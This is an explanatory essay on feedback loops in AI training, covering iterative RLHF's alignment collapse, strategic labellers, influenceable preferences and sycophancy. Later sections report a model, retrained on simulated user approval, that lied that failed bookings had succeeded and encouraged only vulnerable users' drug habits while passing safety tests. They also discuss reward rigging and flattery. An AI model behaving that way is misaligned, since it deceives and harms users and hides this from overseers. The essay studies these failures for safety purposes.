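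| Lender with no constraint | 43% of A and 43% of B qualified | None | Equal approval rates |
| Lender under equalized odds | 53% of A and 33% of B qualified | Met | Approval rates 14 points apart |
| Lender under demographic parity | 88% of A and none of B qualified | Met | Equal approval rates, but no qualified members in B |
| Video service | All of A and none of B participating | None | One audience lost |

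Retraining would leave all four policies unchanged, so an auditor who checked only whether the policy had stopped changing would pass them all. But the lender with no constraint ends up satisfying demographic parity, while the lender that enforces parity ends up with the most unequal population.

*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* constructs an extreme case. Suppose a school forecasts each student's chance of graduating. The true chance is one percentage point higher than the forecast if the forecast is 50% or less, and one point lower if it is above 50%. A school that switches at random between 50% and just above 50% is right on average, and no other forecast would do noticeably better on the resulting data. The school's forecasts have a squared error of 0.25, the worst possible in this setting.

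If 1% of students would graduate under a forecast of 0% and 99% under a forecast of 100%, both forecasts would have an error of only 0.01, so both are optimal. A loss that measures only accuracy is the same for both outcomes. Moving from stability to optimality therefore helps only if L measures something people care about.

These theorems also don't cover the constrained training that developers use for alignment. They assume that the developer chooses from a fixed set of policies, but a constraint such as demographic parity depends on the population, so the set of policies that satisfy it changes whenever people respond. If constrained retraining comes to rest, the final policy satisfies V on the population it has caused, as the lender's does under demographic parity. But εβ/γ < 1 doesn't guarantee that this retraining will come to rest, and the result on mixtures doesn't guarantee that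 a mixture, or any policy in it, will satisfy V.

Stability is still an attractive target because it is easy to check. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that a developer can test it with data from one policy, by retraining and seeing whether the policy changes. But to confirm that a policy is optimal, the developer must know what population every other policy would produce.

### Measuring the response

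Under Hardt's assumptions, a developer can calculate the strength of the feedback from two retrainings. In the example with the penalty, the prediction for video A fell by 0.50 and then by 0.1875, so the second change was 0.375 times the first. Multiplying 0.375 by 1 + δ, which is 4, gives a feedback strength of 1.5. The developer can then calculate the stable signal as 4 × (1.50 − 0.375 × 2) = 3 minutes, without waiting for retraining to converge.

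Hardt notes that the calculation fails if the world changes for other reasons at the same time. If a holiday increases watch time between the two retrainings, the ratio includes the holiday's effect as well as the model's. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future*, propose an experiment to separate them. The developer divides cases into regions by the value of some feature and gives each region a fixed prediction, regardless of what the model would have predicted. After a set number of cases, the developer swaps the predictions. If cases of a given kind become more common under one prediction than under the other, the predictions are probably causing the change.

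In simulations, the test detected feedback more reliably when each trial lasted longer, and less reliably when the ordinary model handled more of the cases. It raised false alarms in up to 20% of runs. The researchers built the feedback into their data, so the test's performance on a real population is unknown. The test would be acceptable for sorting videos, but to run it, a bank would have to approve and refuse people according to an arbitrary pattern.

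A gentler option is to vary the policy slightly and measure how the data shift. In *Statistical Inference under Performativity*, Gao, Wen and colleagues (2026) use these variations to estimate how sensitive the population is to the policy, then use that estimate to calculate the uncertainty in a retrained policy. Ordinary formulas understate this uncertainty because they include only the sampling error in the latest data. An error in an earlier policy also changes the population, so it carries over into later policies. Suppose each retraining passes on 80% of the previous error and adds new sampling error of a constant size. After many rounds, a 95% interval from the ordinary formula would contain the stable policy only about 76% of the time. Gao and colleagues found substantial shortfalls of this kind in their experiments, which included a simulated school programme and a system that chooses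 which language model answers each question.

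## When the reward model learns from the policy's own outputs

In ordinary RLHF, the reward model stays fixed while training changes what the policy writes, so the reward model soon scores answers unlike any in its training data. Its errors on these answers matter because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, even when that score is wrong.

*Iterative RLHF* is meant to fix this by repeating four steps:

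1. The current policy writes pairs of answers to a set of prompts.
2. Raters choose the better answer in each pair.
3. Developers refit the reward model to these choices, with or without the older ones.
4. They optimise the policy against the new reward model and return to step 1.

A reward model trained on the policy's own answers is an agent that adapts to the policy, because each change in the policy changes what the reward model learns next.

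### A loop that settles on bad answers

Suppose that only the length of an assistant's answers matters. An answer of y hundred words is worth

U(y) = 10 − 2(y − 3)²

to its readers, so the ideal length is 300 words. The reward model is very crude and gives every answer w points per hundred words. Training maximises this score minus a penalty of 0.04y² for drifting from the original model, which wrote very short answers. The policy therefore settles on a length of y = 12.5w.

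The policy starts at the ideal length, with w = 0.24. Raters give its answers 10 points, but the reward model predicts only 0.24 × 3 = 0.72. The reward model can reduce this error only by raising w, and a higher w makes the policy write longer answers. If each retraining changes w by 0.0016y times the error, the loop runs as follows.

| Retrainings | Length in words | True value | Predicted reward |
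|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 356 | 9.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 415 | 7.3 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 465 | 4.6 | 1.7 |
| 4 | 491 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| Long run | 500 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

At 500 words the reward model predicts exactly the ratings that raters give, so retraining changes nothing. The loop has reached a stable point like those in the previous section. A developer who checked the reward model against the latest ratings would find no error, although readers now get 2 points of value instead of 10.

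*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) calls this kind of failure *alignment collapse*. The policy exploits the reward model's errors, and retraining the reward model on the resulting answers lets the exploitation continue. The paper proves that this happens in an idealised case much like this one, where answers have many features and the reward is a weighted sum of them. In that case, the policy moves only in the direction set by the first reward model, and it overshoots the best point along it.

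With a more flexible reward model, the policy can also keep moving from one error to the next. Raters mark down the bad answers and the reward model learns to score them lower, but by then the policy has moved on to other answers that the reward model overrates.

### The term that standard training leaves out

Gauthier and colleagues treat the loop as a *Stackelberg game*, in which a leader moves first and a follower responds. The policy leads by producing answers, and the reward model follows by fitting the ratings of those answers, much as applicants responded to the bank's threshold.

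Let θ be the policy's parameters, φ the reward model's parameters, and J(θ, φ) the average reward minus the penalty for drift. After retraining, the reward model has the parameters φ*(θ), which depend on the policy. The policy's true objective is therefore J(θ, φ*(θ)), and its gradient has two parts:

total gradient = (effect of θ on J with φ fixed) + (effect of θ on φ*) × (effect of φ on J)

The first part is the usual policy gradient. Gauthier and colleagues call the second part *parameter steering*, because it measures how the policy's answers change the reward model's future parameters. Standard iterative RLHF leaves out the second part and optimises the policy as if the reward model would not change.

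Including the second part is equivalent to training the policy on a different reward, which Gauthier and colleagues call the effective reward:

r̃(x, y) = r(x, y) + ⟨g, I(x, y)⟩

Here r is the reward model's current score for answer y to prompt x. The *influence function* I(x, y) describes how the reward model's parameters would change if that answer counted slightly more in its training data. The vector g is the direction of parameter change that would raise the policy's average score fastest. The angle brackets denote the dot product of these two vectors. An answer gets a bonus if training the reward model on it would raise the policy's future scores, and a penalty if it would lower them.

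In the length example, suppose the reward model has fully adapted to answers of 500 words, so w = 0.4. Nobody has recently rated an answer of 490 words. The extra term changes the comparison between the two lengths:

| Length | Reward model's score | Steering term | Effective reward | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 490 words | 1.96 | +0.80 | 2.76 | 2.78 |
| 500 words | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

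Shortening the answer slightly lowers its present score. But raters would score the shorter answer higher than the reward model predicts, and the steering term includes this difference. A policy trained on the effective reward would therefore keep shortening its answers until they reached 294 words. Only the penalty for drift would make it stop just short of 300.

This works because retraining brings the reward model's scores back into line with the ratings. If the reward model fits numerical ratings by least squares and can shift all its scores by a constant, then after retraining its average score on the policy's answers equals their average rating. A policy that maximises its average score after retraining therefore also maximises its average rating. It gains nothing from an answer that the reward model currently overrates if retraining on raters' new ratings will correct the score.

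### Foresighted policy optimization

Calculating the exact steering term requires inverting a matrix with a row for every parameter of the reward model, which is impractical for large models. Gauthier and colleagues therefore propose a simpler correction, which they call *foresighted policy optimization*. For numerical ratings it adds

−(r(x, y) − U(x, y)) × ‖∇r(x, y)‖²

to the reward, multiplied by a chosen coefficient. The first factor is how far the reward model overrates the answer. The second measures how strongly training on the answer would change its score. The correction lowers the reward of overrated answers and raises that of underrated ones.

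The formula requires the true value U, which developers don't know. A second version instead estimates the error from the reward model's latest update. If retraining lowered an answer's score from 1.8 to 1.5, the reward model was probably overrating it, and the correction is −0.3 times the coefficient. This *lookahead* version needs no ratings beyond those the loop already collects.

Rewarding a policy for its effect on the reward model could also be dangerous. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike et al., 2020) considers agents that learn their reward function while optimising it. Such an agent may steer the learning towards a reward that is easier to obtain. The paper calls a learning process *unriggable* if the agent cannot do this, and shows that a process that only learns facts about the environment is unriggable.

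Honest ratings of a fixed quality nearly meet that condition. But suppose raters see only a tenth of the answers, and the policy can tell from the prompts which ones. If high ratings for those answers also raised the scores of the unseen ones, the exact effective reward could favour excellent answers to the prompts that raters check and careless answers to the rest. The simplified correction largely avoids this incentive because it counts only how training on an answer would change that answer's own score.

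### What the experiments found

Gauthier and colleagues first tested the idea in a simulation where they knew the true utility. Each "answer" was a point in ten dimensions, and utility fell quickly with distance from a single best point. The reward model was a small neural network with two layers of 32 units. In each of 4,000 rounds, it trained on the latest 50 answers, five of them new. Under standard training, the policy first moved towards the best point and then drifted away. Under foresighted training, it reached the best point. Both results held across five random seeds. The correction in foresighted training used the true utility, so the experiment tested the theory more than a usable method.

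The second experiment ran for 500 rounds on a real language model, Llama-3.2-1B. In each round, the policy wrote eight short answers to one prompt. Standard training chose the answer with the highest reward, while foresighted training chose the one with the highest sum of reward and correction. The policy then learned to imitate the chosen answer, and the reward model learned by comparing that answer with a reference answer.

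A frozen copy of Llama-3.2-1B stood in for the human raters. Of two answers, it tended to prefer the one it was more likely to write itself, word for word. One version of the foresighted method could use these preferences when choosing among the eight answers, but the lookahead version could not.

After training, another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the results on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions.

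| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foresighted with access to the preferences, against standard | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead, against standard | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Foresighted with access to the preferences, against lookahead | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The 63.2% is a large lead, but that version had information that standard training lacked. Some of the lead may come from consulting the frozen model rather than from accounting for future retraining. Because the frozen model was a copy of the policy's starting point, the correction may also have acted as an extra penalty for drifting from that point.

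The lookahead result tests the idea more fairly, but it is weak evidence. Nearly half of the comparisons were ties. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. Each method was trained only once, so luck in training could explain a difference this size. The lookahead estimate itself worked well, and correctly identified about 93% of the time whether the reward model was overrating or underrating an answer.

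The comparison also left out the model before training, so it shows that the foresighted versions did better than the standard one, but not whether standard training made the answers worse. Some of their wins may reflect caution, because the judge was instructed to penalize confident false statements. For example, the version with access to the preferences declined to say what share of the brain people use, while the standard version claimed 2%. But it also failed to name the United Arab Emirates from a simple description, which the standard version did correctly.

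The derivation also assumes that the reward model's training loss is strongly convex, so that each policy leads to exactly one reward model. Neural network losses generally aren't strongly convex. Gauthier and colleagues checked their simulated reward model at 81 points during training, and the assumption failed at every one. At most of these points, the simplified correction still pointed in nearly the same direction as the full formula. This somewhat supports the simplification, but the full formula depends on the assumption that failed.

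### The case for ordinary retraining

A good theoretical argument supports iterative RLHF. A fixed set of comparisons contains little information about answers that the original model rarely wrote. According to *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026), the error of methods that learn from such a set shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving the error takes four times as many comparisons. If the developer instead uses a first batch to improve the policy, the policy writes more good answers, and the reward model can learn more from the next batch about how good answers differ.

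The policy may stop writing some answers before the reward model has learned their value. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of the loop that guards against this. The developer fits the reward model with a bias towards reward functions under which some policy could do very well, which encourages the policy to try answers of uncertain value. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove that this encouragement is unnecessary in their setting. The developer can instead optimise the policy against the latest reward model, with a penalty for drifting from a fixed reference model. This "greedy" procedure is essentially the one that Gauthier and colleagues call myopic.

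Wu and colleagues measure the policy's total shortfall against the best policy under the same penalty. Over T rounds, this shortfall grows no faster than the logarithm of T, so going from 100 rounds to 10,000 only doubles the bound's logarithmic term. In *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, Kang (2026) proves a stronger result for an easier task, which considers only the answer that the reward model ranks first. The expected total loss from ranking the wrong answer first stays below a fixed limit however long the loop runs.

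Both proofs depend on the penalty for drift. If the reward model's scores lie between −B and B, and η is the inverse of the penalty's weight, then the optimised policy writes any given answer at least e^(−2ηB) times as often as the reference model. With B = 1 and η = 1, an answer that the reference model writes 1% of the time still appears at least 0.135% of the time. Raters therefore still see it and can correct a mistaken score.

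This protection weakens quickly as the penalty gets smaller. With η = 10, the same answer could become as rare as one in 50 billion, and raters would never see it. The theorem would still hold, but its limit on total loss would be too large to be useful. In Kang's simulations, which used η from 1 to 3 and only six possible answers, the reward model learned to rank the best answer first in almost every case well before the hundredth round.

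Kang's theorem needs several other conditions:

- The true reward must be among the functions that the reward model can represent.
- The developer must keep every past comparison and refit the reward model to all of them.
- The best answer to each prompt must beat the next best by at least some fixed margin, under every reward function that the model could learn.

The last condition is doubtful for open-ended writing, where many answers are about equally good. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows that near-ties can make a policy unstable, because a tiny change in the reward can change which answer is best. Suppose two answers differ by 0.01 points, and retraining reverses their order. A policy that always writes the higher-scoring answer switches to the other one. If the reference model writes the two equally often, the policy's probability of choosing the first answer falls from 50.25% to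 49.75% when η = 1, and from almost 100% to almost zero when η = 1,000. Xu proves that *entropy regularisation*, a related technique that rewards randomness in the policy, prevents such jumps but makes the policy less decisive.

Switching between two equally good answers does no harm, but switching is dangerous when the reward model gives the same score to answers that differ in a way it doesn't measure, such as an honest answer and one that merely sounds convincing.

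### Whether the two results conflict

The greedy results and alignment collapse concern nearly the same training procedure but rest on different assumptions. Suppose the crude reward model in the length example were replaced with r = a + by + cy², which can represent the true value exactly. Accurate ratings at three different lengths would determine a, b and c, so the first three rows of the table would be enough if the developer had kept their ratings. Ordinary training would then go straight to 294 words and stay there. The steering term would be zero because the reward model would have no errors left to anticipate.

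But if the developer had thrown away the old ratings and the policy wrote only 500-word answers, the better reward model would not help, because many different curves pass through a single point. With the crude reward model, keeping the old ratings would at best slow the drift, since no value of w can express the idea that an answer is long enough. Ordinary retraining therefore needs both a reward model that can represent what raters care about and ratings of a wide enough range of answers.

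Gauthier and colleagues' own simulations support this reading. They repeated standard training with different reward models and different amounts of stored data.

| Units in each layer of the reward model | Answers kept for retraining | Result of standard training |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Latest 50 | Collapse |
| 256 | Latest 50 | Collapse largely disappears |
| 32 | Latest 500 | No consistent improvement |
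| 32 | All | Policy approaches the best point |

They conclude that collapse is most likely when the reward model has too little capacity to represent the true utility. The last row suggests that forgetting also matters, because the small network did well once it could train on all the data from earlier training.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, found a similar pattern with language models. They trained a 410-million-parameter policy for four rounds using 70-million-parameter reward models, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model in place of human raters. After one round, pushing the policy far from its starting point drove its true score below zero. By the fourth round, policies restarted from the original model each round kept a positive score at the same distance. The reward models had come closer to the simulated raters' preferences,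 though most of the improvement came in the first three rounds and a small gap remained.

Wolf and colleagues got the best results by training each reward model on all the comparisons collected so far. Training on only the latest batch, or on a sample of the same size from all batches, helped less. Averaging the successive reward models did not work as well either, although combining their scores worked better when the individual models were larger.

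Restarting the policy from the original model in each round was the safest choice. When training continued from the latest policy, early damage often persisted. In one setting, the average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the reward model was still receiving fresh comparisons. Retraining can therefore correct the reward model's errors without repairing a policy that has already learned to exploit them. However, restarting discards the policy's progress from the previous round.

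Given these findings, developers could try simpler measures before foresighted training: a larger reward model, a complete record of past comparisons, and a fresh start for the policy. Gauthier and colleagues' language model experiment doesn't show how much their method would add to these measures, because its reward model could adjust only its final layer and learned from comparisons as they arrived, and both conditions favour collapse. Human preferences are more complicated than a simulated rater's, so even a large reward model will probably miss something people care about.

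Both sides also assume the raters' standards stay fixed while the policy changes. If raters start answering strategically, or come to prefer what the policy writes, even a reward model that fits their ratings perfectly can lead the policy away from what people originally wanted.

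## When users steer the model and the model changes its users

People who know their ratings will shape a model have a reason to misreport what they think. Suppose five users each say how blunt an assistant should be, from 0 to 10, and the developer sets its bluntness to the average. They want 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, so honest answers give 4. If the user who wants 6 says 10, the average rises to 4.8. She gets closer to what she wants, but the average squared distance between what the five users want and what they get rises from 2 to 2.64.

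The others can exaggerate too. If all five exaggerate as far as it helps them, their answers settle at 0, 0, 0, 10 and 10. The average is 4 again, so the assistant is as blunt as honest answers would have made it. But a developer looking at these answers would think users fell into two extreme camps, and a reward model trained on the answers would be wrong about what each of the five wants.

### The price of honest feedback

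*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) calls a training method *strategyproof* if no labeller can expect to get a policy they prefer by misreporting, whatever the other labellers do. Its simplest example has two labellers, two possible answers and two features, which could be brevity and warmth. Answer A scores 0.5 on both features, while answer B scores 0.75 on brevity and 0 on warmth. The first labeller values only brevity and the second only warmth. Training picks the answer with the highest total value to the two labellers.

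If both labellers report honestly, A is worth 0.5 to each, and its total of 1 beats B's 0.75. Suppose the first labeller pretends to dislike warmth as much as she likes brevity. Her reported value for A drops to 0, so A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins. She gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the second labeller gets nothing. A similar lie works against a method that maximises the value for the worst-off labeller.

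The damage can be much greater. For one existing method, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a single strategic labeller among any number of honest ones can push the average value almost to zero. The labeller does this by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about but that happens to accompany the answer the labeller wants.

A developer could insist on a strategyproof method, one that never rewards labellers for dishonesty, but in the worst case such a method may achieve only 1/k of the best possible average value, where k is the number of labellers. The proof treats training as an election with the possible answers as candidates. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if three or more candidates can win, the only deterministic voting rule that never rewards a dishonest ballot is one that always follows the same voter. Suppose nine of ten labellers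 give answer A a value of 1 and answer B a value of 0, while the tenth gives B a value of 1 and A only slightly less. A is worth almost 10 in total and B is worth 1. A method that always follows the tenth labeller picks B and gets about a tenth of the value it could.

Kleine Buening and colleagues partly avoid this result by using medians. Their method fits a separate reward model to each labeller, takes the median weight on each feature, and chooses a policy that does well even if the estimates are somewhat wrong. In the bluntness example, the median is 4 whether the last user says 6 or 10. The method requires a policy that can set each feature independently, which rules out cases like the one above, where the briefer answer was also the colder one. Labellers can still gain from lying because of estimation errors, but the limit on that gain halves when each labeller supplies four times as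 many comparisons.

A median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. If 60% of labellers like emojis slightly (+1) and 40% hate them (−10), the median is +1 and the average is −3.4. Kleine Buening and colleagues state that their policy approaches the best one as labellers and comparisons increase, but this requires the median to approach the average. It does when preferences are spread symmetrically, but in the emoji example the gap would remain however many labellers were added.

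This work is all theoretical and doesn't show how often labellers lie. A paid labeller who judges a few hundred comparisons out of many thousands has little to gain from lying. People who get recommendations based on their own clicks have more reason to think about what those clicks will teach the system.

### How far ahead users must look

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models such people mathematically. Unlike in the lending game, the user moves first, by adopting a habit of accepting or refusing certain items, and the feed responds. The user's deliberate side decides whether to start an item, but an impulsive side decides how long to stay with it. The platform wants to maximise that time.

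In one of Shirali's examples, a listener wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract her. Those songs keep her listening for longer, so the feed favours them. She can change its recommendations only by refusing songs she would partly enjoy.

Suppose a calm song is worth 5 to her and one of the singer's is worth 4. A refusal costs her 4 now and gains her 1 on every later recommendation. It is worthwhile only if her horizon, which is roughly the number of recommendations she takes into account, exceeds

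r(b) / (r(b) − r(a)) = 5 / (5 − 4) = 5

where r(b) is the value of the better item and r(a) that of the tempting one. If she looks less far ahead than this, she keeps listening, and the feed goes on playing the singer. The burden is heaviest when the tempting item is nearly as good as the better one: if it were worth 4.5, she would have to look 10 recommendations ahead. The formula applies when other users' tastes have pushed the feed's default firmly towards the tempting item. If enough people share her aims, she can steer it without that much foresight.

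A button for showing disinterest helps, even though pressing it is a nuisance. If pressing it lowers her payoff by 0.5 and the singer's songs hold her attention twice as long as calm ones, the necessary horizon falls from 5 to 3.5. The button helps less when the songs hold her attention longer. If they hold it four times as long, the horizon falls only to 4.5.

The strategic user in this model makes the feed better aligned with her considered interests. Her refusals misrepresent what she would enjoy in the moment, but the platform learns more from them about what she wants from the session than it would from her listening time. A developer therefore can't treat all strategic feedback as corrupted. Shirali has no data on users and assumes they know what each item is worth to them, but cites studies by Haupt et al. and Cen et al. as evidence that people do behave strategically.

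### Which preferences should count

The listener's wish for calm music stays the same throughout. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) ask what alignment means when the system can change what a user wants. In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. Bob now values each round of exposure at −100, but would value it at +100 as a believer. If the system stops showing him the theories, he goes back to his old views. Suppose that doing nothing is worth 0 to him whether or not he is a believer, and that the system plans five rounds ahead.

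| Standard | Value of five rounds of exposure | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | −500 | Nothing |
| His preferences at each moment | −100 + 400 = +300 | Convert him |
| His final preferences | +500 | Convert him |
| Preferences he would have had without the system | −500 | Nothing |
| Preferences he would endorse on reflection | Depends on what they are | Depends |
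| Every version of Bob must find it at least as good as doing nothing | The versions disagree | Nothing |

Nobody in this example lies, and the system has exact information about what each version of Bob wants, so more data about him would not settle what it should do. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no policy is best according to all the preferences the person could come to have.

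Developers choose a standard even if they never discuss one. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommenders trained by reinforcement learning come closest to the moment-by-moment standard, because they count each click as it happens. RLHF for language models comes closer to the final standard, because raters judge an answer after reading it. An answer that wins their approval through flattery or false confidence therefore counts as good.

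Using initial preferences as the standard seems safe for Bob only because he starts out sceptical. If he started as a believer, the system should, by the same standard, keep him one and convert him again if he drifted away. Carroll and colleagues adapt another example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life. By his initial preferences, the assistant should push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he is.

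Standards based on reflection are meant to avoid favouring a person's preferences merely because they came first or last. The best-known is Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", roughly what people would want if they knew more and thought more clearly. But someone still has to decide which of Bob's possible selves is thinking clearly, which was the original disagreement. The last standard in the table removes the need for this decision by requiring all the versions of Bob to agree. However, it often permits nothing, even where some influence would be welcome, as from a tutor or a therapist. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each either allows objectionable influence or is too cautious to be very useful.

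Limiting how far ahead a system plans is only a partial remedy. By the moment-by-moment standard, converting Bob loses 100 over one round, breaks even over two and yields a net gain over three or more, so a system that planned only one round ahead would not convert him. But it would use clickbait, which gains a click now and loses the user's trust later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

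### Legitimate and illegitimate change

Bob's numbers would also fit a case that most people would approve of, in which a language tutor persuades a reluctant student to practise. The student hates the first lesson (−100) and loves all the later ones (+100). The objection to converting Bob must therefore rest on something that the numbers don't measure.

One answer is that it matters how a change comes about. The essay *4. Risks from causing illegitimate value change (performative predictors)* calls a change in someone's values illegitimate if the person could not direct and correct it, or was seriously hindered in doing so. The student knows what the tutor is trying to do and can stop going, whereas Bob sees only what the system has picked for him and may not know that it is picking.

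The essay argues that systems built to predict people will tend to cause illegitimate change, because people with simpler wants are easier to predict. An assistant that guesses what its user would like for dinner could raise its success rate, without anyone intending it, by narrowing her tastes until she always asks for a burger and fries.

A researcher who replied to the essay disputed this mechanism, arguing that training doesn't always reward predictability, since a person with erratic tastes who is easy to please may earn the system more reward. The researcher also distinguished influence that training rewards from influence that is only a side effect. Most recommenders, according to the researcher, optimize only for the next click, so if they make people's tastes more alike, they do so by accident. The researcher saw the greater danger in systems that plan over many steps. That danger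 would remain even if the company cared only about its users' interests, because the company still couldn't specify which changes to users were legitimate.

The essay's author agreed with most of this, but replied that it depends on where one draws the boundary around the system. The surrounding economy may still reward a side effect of one algorithm. For instance, if a company tests many versions of a feed and keeps the most profitable, it may select for influence that none of the algorithms planned.

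This definition would be easier to use in a review than in training. A reviewer can check whether users know that a feed adapts to them, and whether they can reset it or leave. To include legitimacy in the constraint V, a developer would need to measure how far people direct their own changes, and the essay doesn't give a way to do that.

### Models that exploit feedback

The clearest experimental evidence that training on users' approval can go badly wrong comes from simulations. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small safety-trained model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models simulated the users.

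Within a few rounds of retraining, the model learned harmful ways to please users. It told them that failed bookings had succeeded, and it gave users with a drug problem the encouragement they wanted. In a later experiment, only 2% of the simulated therapy users were vulnerable, meaning they would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background descriptions and encouraged only them, while giving everyone else proper advice.

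A constraint on average behaviour would barely register this, because a model that harms every vulnerable user and nobody else has an average harm rate of only 2%. The model also scored no differently from the original on standard tests for toxic language and *sycophancy* (flattering people or agreeing with them at the expense of accuracy).

The remedies that Williams and colleagues tried were unreliable. Adding ordinary safety data, even when it made up three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm but improved the model's scores on safety tests. Using another language model to filter out bad conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking task, though, it led the model to replace the lie with a subtler trick, talking users out of the trip by, for example, asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

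In these results, a model exploited feedback from a population that the researchers had fixed in advance. In one setting, simulated users took up harmful habits on the model's advice and then rated it well, but Williams and colleagues call that setting unrealistic. They argue that the results matter as long as a small share of real users would reward harmful answers. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who found in a study with real people that RLHF can teach a model to mislead its evaluators.

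A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April, three days after completing the release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

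Before the launch, the standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and launched the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision and began adding such tests. OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that a single default personality could not suit 500 million weekly users.

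The withdrawal is good evidence that approval from real users can mislead a developer. It is weaker evidence about the thumbs data in particular, because OpenAI did not separate the effect of that data from the effects of the other changes. The update also lasted only a few days, so it provides little evidence about whether users changed.

Sycophancy persisted afterwards. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini agreed with users' stated views 72% of the time on one benchmark when given no special instructions, and 55% of the time when told to put accuracy first. But *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) compared 102 models from 17 companies, using the same 60 opening messages, and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

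### What flattering answers do to people

Several experiments hold the model fixed and measure changes in its users. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), people discussed personal conflicts with an AI model. Compared with the other group, those who talked to a sycophantic version rated themselves about 1.1 points more in the right, about 0.5 points less likely to repair the relationship, and about 0.5 points more likely to use the model again. This combination is worrying because a developer who trained on people's willingness to return would be rewarding the version that made them less willing to repair their relationships.

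Flattery can also do harm by leaving users' mistakes uncorrected. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) compared a more and a less sycophantic chatbot by testing what novices believed about a problem-solving task before and after they worked on it with a chatbot. With the less sycophantic one, more of their wrong beliefs became neutral or correct.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) shows mathematically that even a user who reasons perfectly can go wrong. Suppose a hidden rule allows any whole number, but a user thinks it is equally likely to allow only even numbers. She asks a chatbot for examples. Random examples would soon include an odd number and refute the even-only rule. A sycophantic chatbot gives her only even numbers, all of which fit the true rule. If she takes these for random examples, each one doubles the odds in favour of the wrong rule, and after five she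 is 97% sure of it. In the paper's experiments, chatbots with their default settings behaved much like ones that deliberately looked for confirming examples.

The user in this example goes wrong because she doesn't realise that the chatbot is choosing examples to suit her. Conlon and Schwardmann think people usually allow for this, and they have the strongest evidence against the fear that flattery drives people to extremes. They gave 1,500 participants decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and most then discussed the decision with an AI model before making it. The model was clearly sycophantic, raising 63% more arguments for a participant's leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together if they chatted with the model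 than if they didn't. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected people to move further apart.

The likely explanation is that slanted advice still contained useful information. On tasks with a correct answer, the chat made people more accurate. When Conlon and Schwardmann made the model much more sycophantic, people converged less, but they did not end up detectably further apart than people who had no chat. People who used AI less than once a week also converged less, perhaps because they were less used to discounting flattery.

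The experiments on whether people want sycophancy compare different things, which may be why they seem to disagree. Conlon and Schwardmann note that the study of personal conflicts compared a sycophantic model with one designed to avoid sycophancy and had no group without AI. Naveed and Fain tested four versions of one model, with about 200 people discussing policy questions and another 200 getting feedback on emails they had written.

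| Comparison | Effect on judgment | Effect on approval |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic model against an anti-sycophantic one, on personal conflicts | People felt more in the right | More likely to return |
| Ordinary model against one told to put accuracy first (Naveed and Fain) | No clear difference in how often opinions changed, but less loss of confidence | Rated more respectful, satisfying and trustworthy |
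| More sycophantic model against the ordinary one (Naveed and Fain) | No clear difference in how often opinions changed | No clear difference |
| More sycophantic model against the ordinary one (Conlon and Schwardmann) | Opposite-leaning people converged less | Rated less useful and less enjoyable |

These results suggest that people penalise a model for being less agreeable than the ones they are used to, but don't reward it for being more agreeable. Training on average approval would then tend to keep sycophancy near its present level rather than raise it. That level is already harmful. When users repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, Naveed and Fain's ordinary model was right 60% of the time, against 82% for the version told to put accuracy first. Averages can also hide the vulnerable minority that Williams and colleagues worried about.

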